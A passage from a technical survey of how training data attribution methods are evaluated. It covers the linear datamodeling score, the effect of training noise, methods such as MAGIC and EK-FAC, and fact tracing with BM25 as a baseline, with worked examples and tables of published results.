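5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each query and average the correlations.

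One set of retrained models serves every query and every method, which is why a test can cover thousands of queries.

Suppose a method gives four training examples the scores 4, 2, 1 and 0. There are six subsets of size two, and retraining on each gives these outputs:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining | Rank by sum | Rank by output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
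| 1, 3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 4 | 4 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2, 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 5 | 6 |
| 3, 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 6 | 5 |

Four subsets are one place out, so the squared rank differences $d^2$ add up to 4 and

$$\text{LDS} = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{M(M^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{24}{210} = 0.886.$$

No other set of scores could do better on these outputs. Alongside example 1, example 4 gave a higher output than example 3 (0.6 against 0.5), but alongside example 2 it gave a lower one (0.1 against 0.4). Fixed scores can't reproduce both orderings. The examples might interact, or the training runs might have been noisy, and six numbers are too few to tell which.

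Evaluations vary widely in size. *Daunce* (2025), a paper on an attribution method based on uncertainty estimates, uses 2,000 random halves of the training data and 10,000 queries. Park and colleagues consider 100 to 500 retrained models enough, because the average over queries settles quickly.

### Why the test removes so much data

The alternative to removing half the data is to measure the effect of each example directly. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) show how unreliable this can be in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*. They removed each image in turn from two very small training sets, one of 150 handwritten digits and one of 500 CIFAR-10 photographs. For each removal, they compared ten networks trained with the image and ten trained without it, using the last five checkpoints of each. They then tested whether the change in loss on each test image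 stood out from the variation between runs.

Removing a single training image mostly had no detectable effect. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the removed image had no effect. It averaged 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs. A well-calibrated test would average 0.5 if no image mattered, so the photographs show no sign of an effect in the typical pair. Random initialization caused most of the noise. When all runs started from the same parameters and only the batches differed, the averages fell to 0.025 for the digits and 0.487 for the photographs.

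Larger networks were noisier. With the starting parameters fixed, the average p-value on the digits rose from 0.025 for a two-layer network to 0.370 for a three-layer one, and to 0.786 for a vision transformer fine-tuned with LoRA. In the main comparison of methods, on the digits, the average scores from influence functions and from gradient similarity did not correlate with the average leave-one-out effects. The cosine version of gradient similarity was much more stable across runs than the effects it was meant to estimate, so the stability of a method's scores is not evidence that they are accurate. A few pairs of images showed a consistent effect, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend evaluating methods only on such pairs.

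Random subsets avoid much of this problem because they change many examples at once. If effects add up, the outputs for different subsets vary with a standard deviation of about

$$s\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual effects. With 50,000 examples and random halves, that is 112 times $s$, so noise that hides every single effect may still leave the differences between subsets visible.

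The choice of $\alpha$ therefore matters a great deal. If a test removes only 1% of the data, the multiple falls from 112 to 22, and the signal's variance is about 25 times smaller relative to the same training noise. Ilyas and Engstrom can remove 1% in their tests of MAGIC because their single-model setting has no training noise. An LDS from such a test is not comparable with one from random halves and fresh seeds.

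### Scores fitted to retrained models

Datamodels reverse the procedure by fitting scores directly to retraining results. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small networks on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, at about 17 seconds each. For each test photograph, they recorded the margin, which is how far the network's raw score for the correct class exceeded its highest score for a wrong one. They then ran a regression for each test photograph, with a penalty that pushed many coefficients to zero. Each training photograph's coefficient is its attribution score for that test photograph.

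They tested the predictions on new random halves, training 100 models on each and averaging the margins. The correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. This correlation pools all the test photographs, so it is partly due to some photographs being easier than others. The LDS excludes that effect by computing a separate correlation for each query. But predicted and actual margins also agreed for individual photographs. A sum of fixed scores can therefore predict very accurately the average margin of deep networks trained on a random half of this dataset.

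Park and colleagues treat datamodels as a kind of oracle, nearly ideal under the LDS but usually requiring far too much compute to use. Most researchers have to get as much as they can from a small number of retrained models.

### Training noise lowers the score

In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) analyse three sources of error in the LDS: noise in the retrained models, noise in the attribution scores, and too few subsets. They retrained many models for each of three tasks. For CIFAR-10, they trained a small image network on 300 subsets with 40 seeds each. For QNLI, a task of deciding whether a sentence answers a question, they fine-tuned BERT on 400 subsets with 20 seeds each, and they did the same for GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.

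Let $F(S)$ be the average output over all possible training runs on subset $S$. One run gives $F(S)$ plus noise, and averaging $R$ runs divides the noise variance by $R$. The noise does not depend on the method's predictions, so it leaves their covariance with the outputs unchanged. It does make the outputs more variable, and a correlation divides by that variability. The result is

$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

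where $\lambda$ is the variance of the training noise divided by the variance of $F(S)$ across subsets. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904.

The median $\lambda$ over queries was 3.43 for CIFAR-10, 0.19 for QNLI and 0.39 for WikiText-2. Putting these values into the formula gives the fraction of the true correlation that a test would measure:

| Task | $\lambda$ | One seed | Five seeds | Twenty seeds |
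|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

With five seeds per subset, a common choice, a method with a true correlation of 0.50 would score about 0.39 on CIFAR-10, 0.49 on QNLI and 0.48 on WikiText-2. A perfect method would score only 0.77 on CIFAR-10. The same noise affects every method tested on a given bank, so it should rarely change which one scores highest. But it can easily mislead someone who compares scores across tasks, or across papers that used different numbers of seeds.

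Noise is thus a minor problem for the two language tasks, at least with five seeds. It could be worse for pretraining, which usually starts from random parameters. The QNLI and WikiText-2 runs all started from the same pretrained checkpoint, while the CIFAR-10 networks started from random parameters. Random initialization was also the larger source of noise in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments.

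Using more seeds per subset reduces the attenuation, but for a fixed number of training runs it leaves fewer subsets for estimating the correlation. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise and subtract it, which takes as few as two seeds per subset. Suppose the two-seed averages have a variance of 5 across subsets, and single runs on the same subset have a variance of 6. Averaging two runs reduces the noise variance to 3, so the signal variance is 5 − 3 = 2. The correction then raises a measured correlation of 0.30 to $0.30 \times \sqrt{5/2} = 0.47$.

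Under the paper's error bounds, halving the error takes four times as many retrainings with the correction and eight times as many with plain averaging, even if the number of seeds is chosen optimally. In the experiments, the authors also used the correction to reproduce the ordinary five-seed LDS, including its attenuation, from two seeds per subset. This took two to five times fewer retrainings for the same accuracy, and 2.3 to 3.3 times fewer on WikiText-2.

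The derivation uses Pearson correlation, which compares values and not ranks. To convert to Spearman, Vary and colleagues assume that predictions and outputs follow a joint normal distribution, which gives

$$\rho_{\text{Spearman}} = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\!\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{Pearson}}}{2}\right).$$

The two correlations differed by at most about 0.02 across 220 settings, and the conversion was accurate to within 0.006 on average over queries. The normality assumption held less well for the two language tasks. The WikiText-2 runs also shared their seeds across subsets, which the error bounds do not account for. Neither problem seems large enough to undo the savings.

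### Noisy scores and too few subsets

Attribution scores are noisy too. They can change with the trained model they are computed from, the random projections in TRAK, and the random sampling that EK-FAC uses to estimate curvature. Averaging the scores over $E$ independent runs of the method helps in the same way as averaging retrained models, with a noise-to-signal ratio $c$ in place of $\lambda$ and $E$ in place of $R$.

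But a low LDS correctly reflects this noise as part of the method's performance, because someone who computes scores from a single model gets the noisy scores. The formula can predict how much a larger ensemble would help. Vary and colleagues used it to predict the LDS of larger ensembles to within 0.008 from two runs, or from five for the single-model version of TRAK on CIFAR-10.

Using too few subsets makes the LDS noisy and biases it towards zero. With 50 subsets, the correlation for a single query would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.14 even if the method's scores had no predictive value. Averaging over many queries reduces the noise but not the bias. With normally distributed values and a true LDS of 0.48, the expected result is about 0.39 with four subsets and 0.47 with 50.

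A correction that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1948 removes this bias. On CIFAR-10, 32 subsets with the correction were as accurate as 96 without it, and four subsets gave a typical error of 3.2% relative to the full bank of 300. The four-subset result still required 160 retrained models, because it averaged 40 per subset, and it also averaged over 2,000 queries. For tests that use 50 or more subsets, this bias matters much less than training noise does on a task like CIFAR-10.

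A method's own settings can matter more than any of these errors. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng et al., 2025) varied the settings of several common methods and measured the LDS with 50 retrained models. For one version of influence functions, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. TRAK did worse with larger gradient projections, which should preserve more information, until the researchers also increased its damping. The best settings differed between datasets. A low LDS can therefore mean that nobody tuned the method, and tuning it against the LDS requires the retraining that attribution is meant to avoid. The paper proposes a way to choose the damping without retraining, but the other settings remain a problem.

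### What a high LDS leaves open

People who use attribution on a language model usually read the few passages at the top of the list. The LDS reveals little about whether a method gets those passages right. For example, a model might have 50,000 training examples whose effects add up exactly. Ten of them have an effect of 10 units each, and the effects of the rest vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A method that scores the ten important examples as zero and gets all the others right would have a correlation of 0.99 with the retrained outputs. A method that finds exactly those ten and scores everything else zero would be far more useful to an investigator, but its correlation would be only 0.14.

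The LDS does not test the size of the effects either. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves all the rankings unchanged. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of the methods they compared with MAGIC before plotting them against the true losses. The LDS also does not test the signs of the effects, because all the subsets have the same size. In the worked example, subtracting 4 from every score gives 0, −2, −3 and −4, and lowers every sum by 8. The LDS is still 0.886, although three of the examples now count as harmful and none as helpful.

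The target is also an average over training runs, so finding examples that mainly affect how much the output varies between runs doesn't raise a method's score. Mlodozeniec and colleagues predicted that removing certain handwritten digits would change the variance of a network's output a lot and its mean only a little, and retraining confirmed this.

Predicting the effect of removing a chosen group needs a separate test, which Ilyas and colleagues ran for datamodels. For each test photograph, they removed between 10 and 1,280 training photographs, chosen by several rules, including the highest datamodel scores, influence scores and visual similarity. Predicted and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on a set of satellite images. Pooling groups of such different sizes makes the effects easier to rank, because removing more photographs usually has a larger effect.

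Ilyas and colleagues also used datamodels to choose which training photographs to remove. For a fifth of the test photographs they examined, removing 40 or fewer training photographs was enough to make the network misclassify them. The best alternative method needed to remove more than 600. Scores fitted to random subsets can therefore predict targeted removals well, at least when 300,000 models go into fitting them. This doesn't guarantee that a method with an LDS of 0.4 will also predict them well. Ilyas and colleagues also found that the best value of $\alpha$ for fitting datamodels depended on the kind of removal being predicted.

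The LDS is harder to use for properties that many training examples share. *Concept-TRAK* (2025), a paper on image generators, rejects it for tracing a concept to training images when more than half of them contain the concept. As with a repeated fact, random removal leaves plenty of examples behind, and the effect may rise sharply only once enough of them are gone. The paper instead checks whether the top-ranked images contain the concept. This avoids the problem of leftover examples but doesn't test how the model would change if those images were removed.

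Sums of scores also lose information about how groups of data combine. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, in which the model succeeds only if it has seen group 1 or 2 and also group 3 or 4. By symmetry, each group's Shapley value, its average contribution over all orders of adding the groups, is 1/4. Every pair of groups therefore has a sum of 1/2, but a model trained on a pair succeeds for four of the six pairs and fails for the other two. Because the predictions are all tied, the LDS for subsets of two groups is undefined, even though the Shapley values are exactly right.

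Heidari and colleagues tested how much interactions between groups of training data matter by training small transformers on a reasoning task in which different groups taught different steps. They fitted models that could represent interactions between eight groups, then predicted the results of retraining on unseen subsets. For one of these models, the direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.738 with the real outcomes. Reducing the same model to one Shapley value per group and summing the values gave an LDS of 0.386. In a version with 24 groups, they removed every group that taught one required step. A datamodel with fixed scores then had a typical error of 2.74, compared with 1.40 for their best interacting model.

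They designed these tasks to contain strong interactions, and the gap was smaller in a more ordinary experiment. When they fine-tuned the language model Qwen2-7B on different combinations of documents about sports and music, fixed scores explained 58% of the variation in held-out outcomes, and a single model with interactions explained 67%.

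## Retraining on random subsets: how well methods predict language models

Researchers can repeat a small fine-tuning run hundreds of times, so most LDS results for language models come from fine-tuning. Quirke and colleagues compared the LDS of four methods over 50 queries, using their 400 retrainings of GPT-2 (about 124 million parameters) on Wikipedia text.

| Method | LDS | Pearson correlation | Chance of ordering two subsets correctly |
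|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | 0.979 | 93% |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | 0.431 | 64% |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | 0.295 | 60% |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | 0.206 | 57% |

The last column converts the Pearson correlation $r$ into the probability of correctly guessing, from the summed scores, which of two models retrained on randomly chosen subsets has the lower loss on the query. If predictions and losses follow a joint normal distribution, this probability is $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arcsin r$. For EK-FAC, which Grosse and colleagues used on models of up to 52 billion parameters, it is about 60%.

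The 95% confidence intervals for the four LDS values don't overlap, so their order is fairly secure for this task. TrackStar's low score is probably due in part to compression, since Quirke and colleagues kept only 1,024 numbers per network module for TrackStar but used full gradients for EK-FAC. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) tested TrackStar on GPT-2 with a larger set of Wikipedia articles. Its LDS rose from 0.134 to 0.262 when they stored sixteen times as many numbers per example.

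### How MAGIC works

MAGIC differentiates the query loss through the whole training run in five steps:

1. Fix everything random about training, including the initial parameters and the data order, so that the same data always produces the same model.
2. Train once on all the data, saving enough checkpoints to reconstruct the state of training at any step.
3. Compute the gradient of the query loss with respect to the final parameters.
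4. Go back through training one step at a time. At each step, record how extra weight on each example in the batch would have changed the query loss, then convert the gradient into one for the state before that step.
5. Add up the records for each example. The total is the exact derivative of the query loss with respect to that example's weight.

To predict the effect of removing a group, MAGIC extrapolates linearly, adding up the members' derivatives and reversing the sign.

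The one-parameter model from the earlier sections is small enough to work through by hand. The training points are A at (1, 1), B at (1, 3) and C at (2, 4), and the query is at (2, 5). Training starts at $\theta = 0$ and takes two gradient steps on the summed loss with a learning rate of 0.1. The parameter moves to 1.2 and then to 1.68, where the query loss is 1.34 and its slope is −3.28.

B's gradient is $\theta - 3$. In the second step, which starts from 1.2, each unit of weight on B raises $\theta$ by 0.18, which contributes $-3.28 \times 0.18 = -0.59$ to the derivative. The second step also shrinks any earlier change in $\theta$ to 40% of its size, so the slope before that step is $-3.28 \times 0.4 = -1.31$. In the first step, each unit of weight on B raises $\theta$ by 0.3, which contributes $-1.31 \times 0.3 = -0.39$. The two contributions add up to −0.98, so MAGIC predicts that removing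 B will raise the query loss by 0.98.

Repeating the two steps without B gives $\theta = 1.35$ and a loss of 2.65, a rise of 1.30. The derivative is exact, so the whole error comes from extrapolating linearly. The error is large here because B is a third of the dataset.

### MAGIC on GPT-2 and Gemma-2B

Ilyas and Engstrom introduced the GPT-2 task that Quirke and colleagues reproduced. The model trains four times on each of 4,608 passages of 512 tokens. Ilyas and Engstrom also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, using LoRA on roughly 300,000 instruction examples. The queries were 32 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When they removed a random 1% of the training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. EK-FAC's result is surprisingly poor given its LDS of 0.257 on GPT-2, and one possible reason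 is badly chosen damping.

MAGIC's predictions get worse as more data is removed. Ilyas and Engstrom found near-perfect scores when they removed 1% of the data and lower scores at 20%, the most they tested. How quickly the score falls depends on the training run. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) found that MAGIC's LDS for an image classifier fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when the share removed rose from 1% to 5%. For a small language model they fine-tuned on short stories, it was above 0.99 at both levels. Fine-tuning from a good starting point probably changes the parameters less, which would keep the effects of removal closer to linear.

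The requirement that training be smooth is hard to satisfy with Adam, the optimizer developers usually use to train language models. Adam divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. Where that average is close to zero, the square root is extremely steep, and the derivative through training can become extremely large. Ilyas and Engstrom prevent this by adding a small constant inside the square root. Quirke and colleagues describe this constant as sensitive, and for GPT-2 they used a value a hundred times larger than the original.

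MAGIC therefore can't be applied directly to a model already trained with ordinary Adam. An investigator would have to repeat the run with the modified optimizer, and the scores would describe the new model. Quirke and colleagues note that when a developer has released only a model's final parameters, MAGIC and SOURCE can attribute only fine-tuning that the investigator carries out.

MAGIC's computation also grows with the number of queries. Each query takes three to five times the compute of training, so 50 queries take as much as 150 to 250 training runs. Beyond roughly 100 queries, MAGIC would take more compute than the 400 retrained models in Quirke and colleagues' test. But for a single query, Ilyas and Engstrom found MAGIC 20 to 100 times faster than TRAK or EK-FAC on their image task, because those methods must process the whole training set before scoring anything.

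### Why fixed randomness changes the score

MAGIC's LDS of 0.98 is not comparable with an LDS from models trained with fresh seeds, because training noise would lower the latter. Vary and colleagues measured a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.39 for GPT-2 on WikiText-2 using random halves of the data. If effects were additive, the ratio would rise to about 10 in a test that removed only 1% of the data. With one fresh seed per subset, a method that predicted every average effect exactly would then have an LDS of about 0.30.

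Fixing the randomness also changes the effect that the methods are meant to predict. Part of an example's effect would recur in most training runs, and the rest is specific to one run, perhaps because of where the example fell in the data order. MAGIC's derivative includes both parts. EK-FAC uses only the finished model and ignores the data order, so it is unlikely to predict the run-specific part.

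The gap between 0.983 and 0.257 therefore comes partly from MAGIC's more accurate derivative and partly from a target that suits it. Ilyas and Engstrom keep the randomness fixed in all their experiments, so their results don't show how well MAGIC's scores, averaged over several seeds, would predict models trained with new seeds.

### Sharing the computation among queries

Chen and colleagues reduce the computation for large numbers of queries by running MAGIC on mixtures of them. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several queries' gradients produces the same weighted sum of their influence scores. With 500 queries, 100 backward passes give the scores for 100 mixtures. The method treats each query's scores, one per training example, as a vector, and estimates that vector by projecting it onto the space that the mixtures span. Computing the projections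 requires an extra forward pass through training for each mixture.

To test the approach, they fine-tuned a 92-million-parameter model on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a set of simple short stories. Each query was the log-probability of the token that followed a held-out passage. They retrained the model 300 times without a random 1% of the passages and another 300 times without a random 5%, keeping the randomness fixed. The table gives the LDS for 500 queries with 1% removed.

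| How the backward passes are used | 50 passes | 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| SPELL, their method for a high LDS | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Random mixtures | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| One query per pass, randomly chosen | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Best mixtures, chosen with all the exact scores known | 0.46 | 0.61 |

Running MAGIC separately on all 500 queries gave a correlation of 0.995. SPELL reached a little over half that with a fifth as many backward passes.

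A rough calculation suggests why it doesn't get closer. The LDS of a projected vector is approximately the share of its length that lies in the measured space. If the 500 vectors had nothing in common, 100 mixtures would capture about a fifth of each vector's squared length, giving an LDS of about $\sqrt{1/5} = 0.45$. The best mixtures raise this only to 0.61, so different queries seem to depend on the training data in largely different ways.

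Sketching is a poor choice for someone who cares about only a few outputs. Using 100 passes on 100 individual queries gives those queries near-perfect scores, but the average over all 500 queries is 0.41, so the other 400 must average about 0.27. SPELL spreads the accuracy over the whole set.

Chen and colleagues also describe MAGE, a variant that recovers the influence scores themselves more accurately than SPELL. With 100 passes, its relative error was 0.53, compared with SPELL's 0.73, but its LDS was only 0.43. MAGE concentrates on the queries with the largest scores, while the LDS weights all queries equally. So the better method depends on whether the size of the effects matters or only their ranking for each query.

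### Whether better curvature helps

Unrolled differentiation needs information from the training run, so most attribution methods for large models use a single checkpoint instead. The main choice is then how accurately to approximate the Hessian. A more accurate approximation might not predict retraining any better, because the influence formula rests on assumptions that fail for neural networks.

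Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested this on 1,797 tiny images of handwritten digits, using networks small enough to compute the exact Hessian. For each combination of depth, width and training length, they trained about 5,000 networks, using 100 random halves of the data with 50 seeds each. More accurate curvature consistently gave a higher LDS. The exact Hessian did best, closely followed by the Gauss–Newton matrix. The others, from best to worst, were a version of that matrix that ignores interactions between layers, EK-FAC, and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its last correction to the size of the curvature.

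Which approximation lowered LDS the most depended on how long the network had trained. The table shows how much each step contributed to the total fall in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC for a network of depth 8.

| Approximation step | After 10 passes through the data | After 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 72% | 5% |
| Ignoring interactions between layers | 13% | 47% |
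| Replacing each layer's curvature with EK-FAC | −2% (a slight gain) | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 18% | 39% |

The early figures may be more relevant to language models, since developers usually stop training before convergence. They also cast some doubt on the standard practice of replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix to remove negative curvatures. Hong and colleagues kept those curvatures, and the exact Hessian still did best after 10 passes. But they discarded all curvatures smaller than 0.0001 in size and used no damping, so the result could differ with damping. Their networks also lacked the attention layers that language models use.

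On GPT-2, Li and colleagues compared two methods that stored the same compressed gradients for 233,000 training passages. LoGRA applies a curvature correction to these gradients, while gradient similarity just takes their dot product. Over 487 queries, LoGRA had an LDS of 0.312 and gradient similarity 0.058, so the correction made a large difference. EK-FAC, which used uncompressed gradients, scored 0.394, and RepSim scored 0.010.

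In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) retrained GPT-2 100 times, each on a random half of WikiText-2, and also found that better curvature estimates improved predictions. EK-FAC predicted the results better than K-FAC or TracIn, which has no curvature correction.

Gradient similarity comes much closer to curvature-corrected methods on some other tests. In Li and colleagues' tail-patch tests on OLMo-3-7B, one extra training step on the top-ranked examples raised the query's probability by 0.55 percentage points with LoGRA's ranking and 0.41 with gradient similarity's. Gradient similarity has an advantage on this test because its dot product estimates the effect of a single training step. A tie between gradient similarity and EK-FAC on such a test would therefore not contradict the large gap in LDS. The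 GPT-2 comparison didn't include the cosine version of gradient similarity, which might do better because it doesn't favour passages with unusually large gradients.

Li and colleagues also ran one of the few direct leave-one-out tests on a language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,024 examples and removed 50 of them, one at a time, comparing runs with and without each example over 50 matched seeds. The average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.36 for LoGRA's scores and 0.40 for those of their own method, LoRIF, which compresses gradients more efficiently and so can keep more information. These methods therefore seem to predict the effect of removing a single example about as well as they predict the effects of random subsets, though 50 examples is a small sample.

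### Settings that need retraining to tune

Some of the differences between methods may come from their settings. Wang and colleagues tripled one method's LDS by changing only its damping. They also found that, for most methods, the training checkpoint used to compute gradients was among the settings that affected the LDS most, though papers often overlook it. Their tests included GPT-2 on WikiText-2 with 50 retrained models. A later checkpoint sometimes gave a lower LDS, and they leave the reason as an open question.

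*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports a test on Pythia-14M, a very small language model, which the researchers retrained on 100 random halves of a Wikipedia dataset. The best LDS they found in a wide search over settings was 0.11, and they attribute the low score to poor understanding of how to choose those settings for language models. The method would probably do worse in ordinary use, because someone without 100 retrained models couldn't run the same search.

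Wang and colleagues' rule for choosing the damping $\lambda$ without retraining uses the ratio

$$\xi_\lambda = \frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1 t_3}}, \qquad t_k = \nabla L_q^{\top}(F + \lambda I)^{-k} F\,\nabla L_q,$$

where $F$ is a stand-in for the Hessian that they compute from the training gradients. The ratio lies between 0 and 1. It approaches 1 when the damping is so large that the damped curvature is nearly the same in every direction, which leaves the curvature correction with almost no effect. It is lower when the damped curvature varies a lot between the directions that matter to the query. They choose the $\lambda$ that brings the average ratio closest to 0.5.

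The value 0.5 was chosen empirically, and 0.4 or 0.6 works about as well. The supporting theory shows only that, under certain assumptions, raising the damping slightly above zero improves the LDS. In six experiments, the rule generally gave a good LDS, often close to the best. None of these experiments, which ranged from logistic regression to a transformer trained on piano music, used a language model.

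### From small models to large ones

The table below collects the main LDS results for language models. A dash means that the paper's main text doesn't give the figure.

| Source | Model and data | Retrained models | Share removed | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2, WikiText | 400 | – | MAGIC 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26, TrackStar 0.18 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B with LoRA, instructions | – | 1% | MAGIC 0.97, TRAK and EK-FAC near 0 |
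| Chen and colleagues | 92M-parameter model, TinyStories | 300 | 1% | MAGIC 0.995, SPELL 0.55 with 100 passes |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-2, WikiText-103 | – | – | EK-FAC 0.39, LoGRA 0.31, TrackStar 0.26, gradient similarity 0.06, RepSim 0.01 |
| *Bayesian Influence Functions* | Pythia-14M, WikiText | 100 | 50% | 0.11 at best |

EK-FAC's scores of 0.26 and 0.39 come from different datasets and retraining procedures, so the difference doesn't mean that one group implemented it better. The largest model in the table has about two billion parameters, and its scores cover only a LoRA adapter. None of these experiments retrained a model on subsets of a general pretraining corpus.

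Researchers working with larger models have had to use other checks. *Daunce* reports the LDS only for an image classifier, and its tests on language models with seven and eight billion parameters remove top-ranked examples instead of random subsets. Heo and colleagues tested compressed influence scores on models with up to 32 billion parameters by measuring how closely the rankings matched EK-FAC's. On GPT-2, compression settings whose top 20 examples agreed better with EK-FAC's also tended to have a higher LDS (rank correlation 0.95). This is good evidence that agreement with EK-FAC can indicate how much information compression loses, but it is no evidence that EK-FAC predicts retraining for a 32-billion-parameter model.

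Another option is to measure the effects of data in small models and assume that they carry over to larger ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets. Six of the datasets each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia, and four came from automatic data selection. For each of six test sets, they tested whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss did the same for the largest model.

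The losses of a 57-million-parameter model correlated strongly with those of the largest model on most of the test sets, even though the small model trained with 175 times less compute. On some tasks, this held even when the small model's answers were no better than random guesses. The correlation was weaker on the question-answering datasets SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially for the smallest model. This may be because larger models learn facts or reading skills that the smallest ones don't learn from any of the training datasets.

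Replacing an entire dataset is a much bigger change than removing a few passages, so these correlations are weak evidence about the scores of individual examples. Khaddaj and colleagues directly tested whether those scores transfer between model sizes only for image classifiers. They computed TRAK scores from small networks and used them to predict the outputs of the largest network after retraining. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from a network 1,000 times smaller. The small network's scores therefore predicted retraining nearly as well as the large network's own, but neither predicted it well.

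For language models, the closest evidence comes from data selection. Khaddaj and colleagues computed attribution scores from models of different sizes and used them to choose pretraining data for a 760-million-parameter model. Scoring models of every size led to a large improvement over random selection, but the improvement began to shrink once the scoring model's training compute fell to a quarter of the large model's. Losses on whole datasets still correlated across a much larger gap, a factor of 175, which suggests that scores for individual passages transfer less reliably between model sizes.

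## Tracing facts to the documents that state them

Fact tracing needs no retraining, so researchers can run it on models and corpora far too large for the LDS. They pick an output whose source looks obvious. For example, if a language model completes "Kenneth Leighton plays ___" with "piano", the likely source is a training document stating that Leighton played the piano, and an attribution method should rank that document near the top.

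1. Choose a set of facts and write each one as a question or an unfinished sentence with a known answer.
2. Mark the training documents that state each fact.
3. Have the method rank documents by their scores for that answer.
4. Check how close to the top the marked documents come.

The usual measure for the last step is mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Each fact scores 1 divided by the rank of its highest marked document, so first place counts as 1, second as 1/2 and tenth as 1/10, and MRR is the average of these scores. If the first marked documents for three facts are in places 1, 4 and 20, the MRR is (1 + 0.25 + 0.05)/3 = 0.43. Moving the second fact's document to first place would raise this to 0.68, but moving the third fact's to tenth would only raise it to 0.45. MRR also ignores every marked document after the first.

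Recall@10 is the share of a fact's marked documents that appear in the top ten. Some papers use the name for an easier measure, which counts a fact as found if at least one marked document is in the top ten. Their figures appear below as hit rates.

### FTRACE and the lead of word matching

*Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the test. Its main benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, uses sentences from Wikipedia abstracts that were already annotated with the facts they state. Each training example is a sentence with the subject or object of a fact hidden, and the model has to fill the gap. The benchmark has 1.56 million of these examples and 31,479 queries, with an average of 83 examples per query marked as stating the query's fact.

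They fine-tuned mT5-base, a multilingual model with 580 million parameters, on the examples. This raised the share of queries for which the right answer was among the model's top three guesses from 24% to 47%. The main comparison uses only facts the model learned during fine-tuning, meaning the right answer was not in its top three guesses before and was its first guess after. This is the best feature of the design, because something in the fine-tuning data must have taught the model the fact, or at least helped it recall something it half knew. That need not have been a marked example, since, as the paper points out, a model could work out that Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that mentions only Honolulu.

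Scoring every example for every query would have taken too much compute, so each method ranked a smaller pool. The pool held all the marked examples, the 100 that BM25 ranked highest, 100 with the same answer as the query and 100 random ones. BM25 scores the same on this pool as it would on the full corpus, because the pool includes its top 100 examples. The smaller pool can only help the other methods, because it has fewer wrong examples for them to rank highly. A method that scores below BM25 on the pool would therefore also score below it on the full corpus.

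| Method | MRR | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Every example with the same answer, in no order | 0.145 | 0.103 |
| BM25 | 0.776 | 0.609 |
| TracIn, fine-tuning checkpoints | 0.486 | 0.560 |
| TracIn, pretraining checkpoints | 0.624 | 0.575 |
| RepSim, fine-tuned model | 0.643 | 0.579 |
| RepSim, pretrained model | 0.606 | 0.549 |
| TracIn and RepSim added together, pretrained | 0.677 | 0.616 |

BM25 clearly leads on MRR and roughly ties with the combined method on recall. It used default settings, while Akyürek and colleagues tuned the other methods and reported the best choice of layers for each. One setting they tested was scaling gradients to length one, without which TracIn's MRR from pretraining checkpoints dropped by 0.33.

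BM25 does well because it gives a lot of weight to rare words. In the version tested, a query word that occurs in $N_t$ of the $N$ examples has a weight of $\log\frac{N+1}{N_t}$, which is then adjusted for how often the word appears in the example and how long the example is. With 1.56 million examples, a surname found in ten of them has a weight of about 12, and a word found in half of them has a weight of 0.7. This formula works well for facts about named people and places. For the Leighton query, all three of BM25's top results stated the fact. None of TracIn's top three did, and they included examples about a priest called Kenneth Augustine Bray and a church on Leighton Road.

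RepSim may also be doing little more than matching words, since it worked best with the output of the embedding layer, which converts each token to numbers before the model uses any context.

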